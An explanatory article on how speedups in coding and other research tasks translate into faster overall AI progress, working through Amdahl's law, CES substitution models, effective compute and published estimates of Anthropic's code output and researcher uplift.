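# How speedups on research tasks add up to faster AI progress

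## What has to speed up for AI research to speed up?

AI research and development is the work of making AI models more capable. It includes searching for better algorithms and training methods, preparing data, and training new models on large clusters of chips. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They now delegate a growing share of this work, especially programming, to their models. How much this speeds up AI progress is hard to estimate, because different parts of the work move at very different speeds.

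Anthropic is a well-documented case in which code output has risen much more than the estimated pace of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet in April 2026, in a passage that Kwa (2026) quotes, the company put AI's effect on its overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold of a doubling (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

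### The path of one research idea

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if the hardest documents came late in training. Someone first has to decide whether this idea deserves a test ahead of all the others. People in the field call skill at making such choices and interpreting the results "research taste". AI Futures (2025) treats it as the one skill besides coding that AI needs to take over this kind of research.

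The next step is to change the program that feeds text to the model and write scripts to launch the test and measure the outcome. AI agents have helped a lot with both writing and debugging this kind of code. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a task speedup of 8 to 12, where the task speedup is how many times faster a task goes with AI than without it.

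Someone must review a code change before it joins the shared codebase. Anthropic has an automated reviewer for this but also reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the pace of the whole process, so speeding up anything else gains little.

Next, the experiment waits for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* sorts the uses of a lab's computing power into research, training and inference (running finished models, whether for customers or for the lab's own coding agents). These uses compete for the same chips. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, and training compute is the computing power used to train the final model.

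When the experiment's turn comes, the lab trains one small model on the old ordering and one on the new. A faster programmer can shorten this wait only by writing more efficient training code. The researcher then has to interpret the result. A small gain in a small model may be noise, or may disappear in a large one, so the researcher often needs another experiment, and the idea has to wait in the queue again.

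If the gain holds up, the lab decides whether to use the new ordering in the next large training run. A mistake here is expensive. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an account of a talk by the head of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes the team's job as reducing uncertainty before the lab commits the compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the large run has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Researchers can judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how well the raw model compresses text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pretraining.

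Writing code is one step in getting an idea into the final model, and it helps with parts of a few other steps. A lab could write code eight times as fast, and most of its ideas could still take about as long as before to reach the final model.

### Four speeds that people confuse

People often conflate four quantities when they argue about AI speeding up AI research. An increase in one can lead to an increase in the next, but each of these steps needs its own argument.

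| Quantity | What it measures | What the step from the previous row depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | The task speedup on coding, per hour spent coding | (start of the chain) |
| Researcher uplift | How many times more useful work a researcher does with AI, over all the tasks of the job, with computing power held fixed | How much of the job is coding, and how far AI helps with the rest |
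| Software progress multiplier | How many times faster algorithms, data and training methods improve than they would without AI help | How far extra research work goes when experiment compute stays the same |
| Overall progress multiplier | How many times faster model capabilities as a whole improve than they would without AI help | How much of normal progress comes from software, and how much from larger training runs |

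Anthropic's eightfold figure is not on this list because it measures code output per day, which also depends on how many hours people spend coding. If engineers used to code for four hours a day, eight times the output means a coding uplift of 5.3 if they now code for six hours, or 16 if they now code for two. Kwa distinguishes output from uplift for this reason, and also warns that AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function.

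The share of work that AI performs is not a measure of speedup either. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public a measure of that share. The share is worth knowing for other reasons, but a lab where AI writes nearly all the code could be moving slightly faster than before or many times faster. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls such fractions relatively useless for judging acceleration, because having AI changes what work a company does.

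That objection also makes researcher uplift hard to measure. People asked how long their current work would take without AI will name a large number, because they have drifted toward the tasks where AI helps most. *My picture of the present in AI*, a set of estimates from April 2026, proposes a better question: how much faster would you have to work without AI tools to be just as well off as you are with them? It estimates the answer at about 1.6 for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the first question might have drawn answers of 3 to 20. A survey by METR (2026) found a similar but smaller gap. Participants reported a median 3x change in the speed of their work from AI tools, but only a 1.4x to 2x change in its value. Both numbers are self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size.

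The better question measures the benefit of AI as serial labor, meaning the same people working faster. Parallel labor means more people, or more copies of an AI model, working side by side. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold serial speedup to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Ten times the parallel labor is a team of ten, which seldom does ten times the work of one person because its members have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. In the example of the reordered documents, nobody can sensibly design the second experiment before reading the first, no matter how many colleagues are available.

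A researcher with a dozen AI agents has gained parallel labor, but its value can still be expressed in serial terms by asking how much faster the researcher would have to work to get the same benefit. Researcher uplift makes this conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state publicly how large its leaders think the serial acceleration is, using a precise definition, instead of giving survey answers that could mean several things.

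The effect of researcher uplift on software progress depends on experiment compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running on it. If everyone at a lab worked three times as fast but the lab got no more chips, ideas would pile up waiting to be tested. Progress would still speed up somewhat, because people could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but there is no reason to expect the full factor of three.

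*My picture of the present in AI* estimates the speedup at most of the steps between individual tasks and overall AI progress. For many specific engineering and research tasks, people at the labs needed three to ten times less of their own time. Engineering as a whole, which includes planning and meetings as well as coding, went about 1.6 times as fast, and overall AI progress went perhaps 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. These are one person's best guesses, mostly without supporting argument, from just before Anthropic announced its much stronger Mythos Preview model, so the figures are surely out of date. The pattern is still useful, because the speedup shrinks at each step for the same three reasons whatever its size: engineering is only some of the labor, labor is only one input to software progress, and software progress is only one part of AI progress.

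### Effective compute and the last link

The last of those causes has a simple formula, which rests on the idea of effective compute. A lab can get a better model by training with more compute or by using compute better, and effective compute puts both on one scale:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

If a new method lets a lab reach a given level of capability with half the training compute, software efficiency has doubled. A model trained with that method then counts as having used twice as much compute. Cotra notes that Anthropic has sometimes called such innovations "compute multipliers".

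When two quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. Suppose that in a normal year, without AI help, software efficiency grows ninefold and training compute grows threefold. Effective compute, which is their product, then grows 27-fold. That is three triplings, two from software and one from compute, so software's share of normal progress, written s, is two thirds.

Now let AI double the pace of software progress while the lab adds training compute at the old rate. Software contributes four triplings in the year and compute still contributes one. Five triplings where there used to be three is a pace 1.67 times as fast. In general:

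overall multiplier = s × software multiplier + (1 − s)

The (1 − s) term is progress from larger training runs, which continues at its usual speed however good the researchers become. For overall progress to double in speed, the software multiplier must be 1 + 1/s.

| Software's share of normal progress (s) | Overall multiplier if software progress goes twice as fast | Software multiplier needed to double the overall pace |
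|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.25 |

Nobody outside the labs knows s very precisely. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 0.6 to 0.8, counting money spent on data separately. Cotra thinks software progress must become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which implies an s between one half and two thirds. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which supports the upper part of the range. The disagreement has a limited effect, since doubling software progress makes overall progress 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast across all these values. Most of the gap between eight and two must come from the earlier links.

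In the April estimates, the overall multiplier was 1.15 to 1.2. With s between 0.6 and 0.8, the formula gives a software multiplier of roughly 1.2 to 1.3. So most of the drop from the engineering multiplier of 1.6 comes before accounting for training compute.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that training compute grows as fast as it would have anyway. If a lab also speeds up its chip purchases, it will progress faster, but AI help with research will be only part of the cause. According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI automating research, and faster growth in compute does not count. The second assumption is that software gains can be distinguished from compute gains. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so whether to credit the method or the compute is a matter of taste.

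### Two traps in the vocabulary

The term "AI R&D progress multiplier" is ambiguous, because people use it, and similar terms such as "R&D speedup", for both of the last two quantities in the chain. AI Futures used it for software progress alone, while others mean the pace of AI progress as a whole. AI Futures has since switched to "AI software R&D uplift", which is clearer.

It is easy to mistake a software speedup for an overall speedup, and doing so changes the answer. Kwa uses a rule of thumb in which the R&D speedup equals researcher uplift to the power 0.55 when compute stays fixed. A researcher uplift of 2.83 then gives a speedup of 1.77, which Kwa compares with Anthropic's threshold for overall progress. Tadepalli presents the same rule as a model of software progress only. If Tadepalli's reading is right, the 1.77 still has to be converted into an overall multiplier. With s at 0.7,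 that multiplier is about 1.54, which is much further from the threshold.

People also confuse a faster pace with a one-time gain. A single discovery that doubles software efficiency doubles effective compute once, and progress then continues at its old rate. For a lab whose effective compute normally grows 27-fold a year, that discovery equals about two and a half months of normal progress. With an overall multiplier of 2, by contrast, the lab makes two years of normal progress in each calendar year for as long as the multiplier lasts.

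If AI increases research effort by a constant factor, progress speeds up at first but then slows again, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Cotra concludes that AI's help must keep growing just to hold a faster pace. AI Futures admits that its earlier forecasting model got this wrong. That model implied that if AI doubled the software research effort and kept it doubled, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Anthropic's April statement denied a "sustained" doubling, so a few fast months would not contradict it.

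## How much does the whole gain when one part gets faster?

How much a coding speedup speeds up a researcher's work overall depends mostly on how much of the job is coding. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a post by the software blogger evnm, illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Using pre-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, which makes that step 15 times as fast. The whole meal takes 46 minutes instead of 60, so it is only 1.3 times as fast.

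### Amdahl's law

Take a fixed amount of work that used to take one unit of time, and let p be the fraction of that time that went to coding. AI makes the coding s times as fast and leaves everything else alone. (Here s is a task speedup, not software's share of progress.) The coding now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job:

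S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the rest of the job still takes 1 − p of the original time, so S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). Saylor Academy gives the example of a 20-hour computer program in which one hour of work has to run on a single processor. Adding processors can make that program at most 20 times as fast.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who disagreed with people who expected the next big advances to come from linking many computers together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs went to "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, so more processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a special-purpose system might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original time,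 which caps the speedup at 5, and cutting it to a third would raise the cap to 7.5. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times and concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. Amdahl's paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, contains no equations, and later writers turned its argument into the formula.

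Most jobs have more than two parts, and AI helps with each by a different amount. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of time that each task took before AI, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the task speedups, then:

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

The overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the speedups on each task, weighted by the time each task took before AI. It equals the total hours the old tasks used to take divided by the total hours they take now. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call this ratio the "uplift on old tasks" in *Formal Uplift*.

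Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 8 hours debugging and 16 hours on everything else. AI then makes the writing four times as fast and the debugging twice as fast. The same work now takes 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 hours, so the overall speedup, S, is 40/24, or about 1.67.

### How researchers and engineers divide their time

To use the formula, you need to know how people spent their time before AI. There is little data on this, and the results depend a lot on what counts as coding.

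*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in June and July 2024. Coding took about 11% of their week, slightly less than meetings at 12%. But the questionnaire had sixteen categories and listed debugging (9%), code review (5%), refactoring and writing tests separately from coding. Only 8% of the invited developers completed it, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push at the time.

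*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) gives a much higher share for 21 developers, who spend 29% of the week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. So coding takes 29% or 53% of their week, depending on whether it includes debugging and running tests. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a field study covering 3,148 working hours, in which 78 professional developers spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. AI can help with that too, but there is no reason to expect the same speedup as for writing code.

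For machine learning researchers, the samples are even smaller. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and all described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Planning and coming up with hypotheses seemed to take much less time. Owen showed them example tasks, such as changing part of a model's architecture and testing the result. One said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

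*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of the time a whole research project takes. Reviewers estimated how long the same research would take by hand. Their 34 estimates ranged from 5 to 90 person-days, with a mean of 37. Modeling, data preparation and feature engineering (turning raw data into useful inputs for a model) together took about half the time. Paper writing, reading the literature and interpreting results took the other half. These figures are guesses about medical data science, but they do describe work without AI.

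People are also bad at reporting how they divide their time. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the most common sign of bad data was shares of work time that added up to 150% or more. METR has these time shares but did not analyze them in its report. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, but it does not estimate how many hours each task takes. Without those hours, we can't calculate the speedup of the whole job from the ratings.

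A reasonable middle guess seems to be that coding, including debugging and running tests, makes up half the job in hands-on machine learning research. The share could be anywhere from 20% to 80% for a particular person.

### Which unknown matters most?

The table gives the speedup of the whole job if AI helps only with coding.

| Coding's share of time before AI | Coding 2x as fast | Coding 10x as fast | Coding takes no time |
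|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Across most of this range, coding's share of the job matters more than exactly how much faster coding gets. If coding is 10x faster, increasing its share from 20% to 80% raises the overall speedup from 1.2x to 3.6x. If coding is half the job, going from 10x to infinitely fast coding raises the overall speedup only from 1.8x to 2x. But if a job is nearly all coding, the difference between 2x and 10x faster coding is still large.

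In the earlier example, Anthropic's eightfold code output could mean a coding uplift of either 5.3 or 16. If coding used to be half the job and the work had stayed the same, the overall speedup would be either 1.7 or 1.9, a much smaller difference.

The table leaves out any help with the rest of the job, which can matter more than further gains in coding. Suppose coding was half the job and is now ten times as fast. If AI also makes everything else 1.2 times as fast, the overall speedup is 2.14x, which is more than the 2x that infinitely fast coding would give on its own. So once coding is about 10x as fast, it's more useful to find out how much AI helps with planning, interpreting results and meetings than to measure the coding uplift more precisely. The limit on gains from speeding up one part also comes up in arguments against forecasts of fast AI progress, for example in *Couldn't the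 Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*.

### Averaging the speedups

The ordinary average of the task speedups, weighted by the time each task used to take, overstates the overall speedup. In the 40-hour week above, it gives 2.4 instead of 1.67. The error gets worse as the speedups grow. If coding was half the job and becomes 100 times as fast, the average is 50.5, while the true speedup is 1.98. Speeding up a four-hour task can save at most four hours, but the average keeps growing in proportion to the task speedup.

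An ordinary average of the speedups is correct only when the weights are hours measured after AI arrived. METR (2026) used coding transcripts from seven of its staff to estimate time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To explain why the overall gain is smaller, METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at 4x and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5x. This is right if the researcher works those hours with AI, because the coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in eight. If those were the hours before AI, the coding now takes one hour, the full day's work takes five, and the speedup is 1.6x.

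### Using time shares from after AI arrived

Mixing up the two kinds of hours can also make the speedup look too small. Suppose coding took four hours of an eight-hour day and then became four times as fast. The same work now takes five hours, one of which is coding, so coding is 20% of the time. Someone who puts today's 20% into Amdahl's formula gets a speedup of 1.18 instead of the actual 1.6.

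Cunningham (2026) calculates in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that a 5x speedup on tasks that took 10% of the time before AI increases output by 8.7%, if the mix of work stays the same. If those tasks take 10% of the time after the speedup, the increase is 40%.

People rarely keep the same mix of tasks, though, because they take on extra work when it becomes quicker to do. METR (2026) gives an example in which AI makes code changes five times as fast to write but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's old tasks go 1.67 times as fast, but the new mix, which has many more code changes, would take three times as long without AI as with it. METR argues that the gain in value normally lies between those two numbers. Epoch AI estimates that in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of working days for 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository produced code that would have taken an experienced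 engineer more than 24 hours without AI. It treats these estimates as only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built something different.

AI also changes what people do during a task. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labeled screen recordings of 74 programming tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and spent some of it writing prompts, checking the output and waiting. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project in which one researcher spent 52.5% of about 80 hours building and running software pipelines. This is weak evidence of how much research time went to coding before AI, because AI agents were already producing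 all of the project's content.

It's probably too late to measure the old shares directly at some frontier labs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic as of November 2026. A time-use survey there would now have to ask people to remember or imagine working without AI.

### Counting hours when the calendar matters

So far, S has measured working hours. A lab also cares about how soon it gets a result, which depends on the longest chain of steps where each has to wait for the one before it. Project managers call this chain the critical path. It can include long stretches when nobody is working, such as training runs.

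In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI research agents improving models on several benchmarks spent 35% to 95% of their elapsed time waiting for training runs and grading. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, they spent 76% to 91% of it waiting. If the runs and grading had taken just as long but the agents had done everything else instantly, they would have finished the AIME projects only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast.

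People can also work on something else while they wait, which makes it hard to say how long a task took. In a later trial by METR (2026), some developers had trouble reporting their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes the time needed to build a candidate chip design, to establish that it is acceptable, and to commit to it physically. Wang warns against multiplying companies' published speedups because these periods overlap and companies measure different parts of the process.

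A made-up project tests the earlier idea of showing a model the hardest documents late in training. A researcher does most of the work, while a colleague writes the evaluation code. The training runs need no human attention.

| Step | Has to wait for | Days before AI | Days with coding 10x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the test | nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Code the new document order | the plan | 8 | 0.8 |
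| Code the evaluation (colleague) | the plan | 6 | 0.6 |
| First training run | the new document order | 10 | 10 |
| Interpret the results | the first run and the evaluation | 2 | 2 |
| Code a follow-up test | the interpretation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Second training run | the follow-up code | 10 | 10 |
| Interpret and write up | the second run | 4 | 4 |

Before AI, the two people worked 24 days in total, 16 of them on coding. With coding ten times as fast, they work 9.6 days in total, a speedup of 2.5.

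The longest chain includes every task except the colleague's evaluation code, which is ready long before the first run ends. This chain took 38 days and now takes 29, a speedup of only 1.31. Coding was two thirds of the labor but only 10 of the 38 days on the chain, or 26%. Amdahl's law gives the correct calendar speedup if you use 26% instead of two thirds. Even if coding took no time, the project would still last 28 days.

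Each speedup is useful for a different question. If the researcher has other projects to work on during the training runs, and enough chips for them, they could finish up to 2.5 times as many projects per year. But anyone who needs this result before choosing the next experiment still has to wait 29 days.

A speedup can also change which chain is longest. Suppose the colleague had been collecting labels from human experts for 15 days instead of writing code for six. Before AI, the labels would have arrived on day 17, before the first run ended on day 20, so they would not have delayed the project. With faster coding, the run ends on day 12.8 and the researcher has to wait for the labels. The project takes 33.2 days, so the project's speedup falls to 1.14. Using the old chain's shares would have missed this delay, so we have to recalculate the whole schedule after each speedup.

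Researchers disagree widely about how much of a real project can't be sped up. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each was asked how much faster one of their past projects would have gone if AI had replaced every employee with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. One researcher said 1.5 times as fast, and others said around ten. With that much labor available, these speedups should be close to the ceiling, 1/(1 − p). They imply that about two thirds of the time in the first researcher's project couldn't be shortened, and at most about a tenth in the fastest projects. Most of the interviewees said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

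### What the law assumes

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) points out, for computers, that the standard formula also fixes how that work is divided into parts. But people can shift their time toward the tasks AI has sped up. Cunningham shows that if they do this sensibly, Amdahl's S is a lower bound on the gain and the task speedup s is an upper bound. If coding is half the job and becomes 10x as fast, the overall gain could be anywhere from 1.8x to 10x. How close it gets to 10x depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else.

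It also assumes that the quality of each step stays the same. That fails if AI writes code with more bugs, because the project then has to repeat coding and testing more times. It also fails if AI writes code with fewer bugs. Forethought's interviewees thought that avoiding all bugs, in a broad sense that could include testing the wrong question, would make the experimental part of a project 1.05 to 5 times as fast.

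Finally, this calculation is correct only if speeding up one step doesn't change how long the others take. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI does more of the research, people may spend more time checking that experiments were set up and run correctly. Suppose again that coding was half the job and is now ten times as fast. If the extra checking makes the other half take 20% longer, the overall speedup falls from 1.82 to 1.54. The other half would have to take 90% longer to cancel the gain completely.

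## Can more of one kind of work make up for too little of another?

Faster coding can gain a researcher more than Amdahl's law predicts if cheap code can take the place of other work.

A bicycle factory that gets twice as many wheels but no more frames can't build more bicycles. Wheels and frames are complements, because each is needed with the other. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Most kinds of work are somewhere in between. For example, a researcher who can't tell which of five orderings of the training documents will produce the best model could think about it for a week, or could have an AI agent code all five and test them. The extra code makes up for a shortage of thought here, but it couldn't make up for a badly chosen question. The tests also use more chips, which are a separate limit.

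Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another, with a larger σ meaning easier replacement. If coding becomes 1% faster relative to other work, a researcher who divides their time well will produce about σ% more code relative to everything else. At σ = 0, code and other work stay in fixed proportion, like bicycle wheels and frames.

### The CES formula

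A production function is a formula for how much output people get from given amounts of each input. The standard one for this problem has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [β n^ρ + (1 − β) o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the value of the research, n is the amount of code, and o is the amount of other work. All three are relative to their levels before AI, so each starts at 1. β is coding's share of the researcher's time before AI.

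AI now makes coding g times as fast per hour and leaves the rest alone. (This g is the coding uplift, which had the letter s in Amdahl's law.) A researcher who spends a fraction t of the time on coding produces n = gt/β and o = (1 − t)/(1 − β). The best split is the one where moving another minute from one kind of work to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative of Y to zero gives

t/(1 − t) = β/(1 − β) × g^(σ−1)

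Putting this split back into the production function gives the researcher uplift, U:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes 1/(β/g + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. At σ = 2 the formula is βg + (1 − β), the ordinary average of the speedups. That average is correct here because researchers shift so much of their time to coding, but it would overstate the gain if the mix of work stayed the same.

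Suppose coding was half the job and is now eight times as fast.

| σ | Researcher uplift (U) | Coding's share of time now | Code output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.78 | 11% | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 26% | 4.2x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 50% | 8x |
| 2 | 4.50 | 89% | 14.2x |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 8.00 | 100% | 16x |

Cunningham proves that a small further speedup in coding, such as 1%, raises total output by that percentage times the share of time researchers then spend coding, which is shown in the third column. At σ = 0, that share is 11%, so another 1% speedup raises output by only 0.11%. At σ = 2, the share is 89% and output rises by 0.89%.

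*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model where a lab divides a budget between machines and people. The model applies to any field and assumes that σ between research tasks is below 1, so as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, their share of spending shrinks and the lab gains less from improving them further.

The value of σ hardly matters for small speedups, as when AI tools only saved a few minutes an hour, but it matters a lot for large ones. In Cunningham's figures, a 1.1x speedup on half the job adds 4.8% to output at σ = 0 and 5.0% at σ = 2. An eightfold speedup on the same half multiplies output by 1.78 at σ = 0 and by 4.5 at σ = 2.

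### Anthropic's code output

Few labs publish anything that could help estimate σ. The main exception is Anthropic's report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose eightfold. The company describes the baseline in one place as 2024 and in another as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years matters little. Including 2025, when output was already climbing, would raise the baseline, so an eightfold rise from it would be a larger increase.

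Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

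Newer figures from Anthropic count code changes across the whole company rather than lines per person. Anthropic (2026) reported merging about 2,500 changes per day in May 2026 and over 30,000 per day in September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, added model release dates to the company's chart, which starts at around 1,000 merges per weekday in January. Anthropic also moved to a new code review system between May and July, which may have altered what counts as one change. Still, the steep growth suggests that the eightfold figure is now out of date.

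### From code output to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa starts from output because it provides information about σ that the hourly speedup doesn't. In the table above, the same hourly speedup is compatible with anything from 1.8 to 16 times as much code. People will spend more hours on code if they find it very useful and fewer if they are short of something else, which affects how much code they produce. The extra tasks that people take on with AI also inflate hourly speedups, which is why METR treated the time savings in its coding transcripts as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

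Let M be code output compared with before AI, so M is 8 here. In the CES model,

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa assumes that coding was half the job and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Under these assumptions, each value of σ determines how fast coding must have become to produce eight times the code, and the resulting researcher uplift.

| σ | Coding uplift needed (g) | Coding's share of time now | Researcher uplift (U) |
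|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The coding uplift varies enormously in this table, but researcher uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for σ from 0.5 to 2. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive figure from METR, gives a short explanation. If code and other work are substitutes, some of the extra code comes from spending more hours on coding, so coding itself must have sped up less than eightfold, which lowers the estimate of researcher uplift. But a given coding speedup also raises researcher uplift more, because code can replace other work. With complements, both effects reverse.

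They cancel almost exactly because of the number 8. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in the logarithm of U is

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.39, and it is 0.08 at M = 8. The term is near zero by coincidence, and it would not be near zero for a very different code output. The next table applies the same model to the increases Kwa cites for earlier quarters and to a hypothetical thirtyfold increase.

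| Code output compared with before AI | U at σ = 0.5 | U at σ = 1 | U at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (last quarter of 2025) | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 5.8x (first quarter of 2026) | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| 8x (second quarter of 2026) | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 30x (hypothetical) | 3.54 | 5.48 | 8.47 |

If code per person has kept rising since June, the method is becoming less useful. With a thirtyfold increase, researcher uplift could be 3.5 or 8.5, depending on σ.

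The eightfold figure also rules out some values of σ. At σ = 0, code and other work must stay in fixed proportion, so people can produce more code only by doing proportionally more of everything else. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double the other half of the job by spending all their time on it, so code output could at most double too. For code output to rise eightfold at σ = 0, coding must have been more than 87.5% of the job, or AI must have made the other work at least four times as fast as well.

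Kwa goes further and argues that σ is at least 0.5. If σ were lower, coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast per hour, and Anthropic's staff would have to spend less than 17% of their time on coding. Both seem unlikely to Kwa. I think the argument is right within the model, but the model assumes that people write only as much code as is good for their research.

### Low-stakes code and wordy code

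So far, every line of code has counted the same, but AI probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts and plotting tools much more than writing the code for an expensive training run, where a mistake could waste a lot of compute. Kwa's second model splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, which are complements with a σ of 0.5 between them. The σ between code and everything else is 1. In this model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes writing low-stakes code 27 times as fast, writing high-stakes code is only three times as fast.

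Suppose researchers previously split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines, they must write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. They then produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code but about four times as much high-stakes code. The total value of the code rises 6.2-fold, less than the eightfold rise in lines, and researcher uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

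Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI. The note's estimate of researcher uplift falls from 2.66 at 30% to 2.33 at 90%.

The note seems to contain a small error. Its formula for the value of code doesn't match its assumption that researchers divided their time well before AI, except when the split was even. With a 90% share, for example, the formula implies that researchers without AI should have spent only 75% of their coding time on low-stakes code. Correcting the weights gives a range of 2.40 to 2.76, with the higher values now at the higher shares. This makes little difference to the conclusion. Kwa says that Claude checked the math but no second person did.

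A bigger problem is that AI code may be wordier than a person's. The best evidence Kwa found is from METR's trial with early-2025 tools, which randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. Ten developers had tasks of both kinds, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a 95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate and calls it sketchy. Dividing by it reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4x, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. (With the corrected weights, it is 1.92 to 2.07.)

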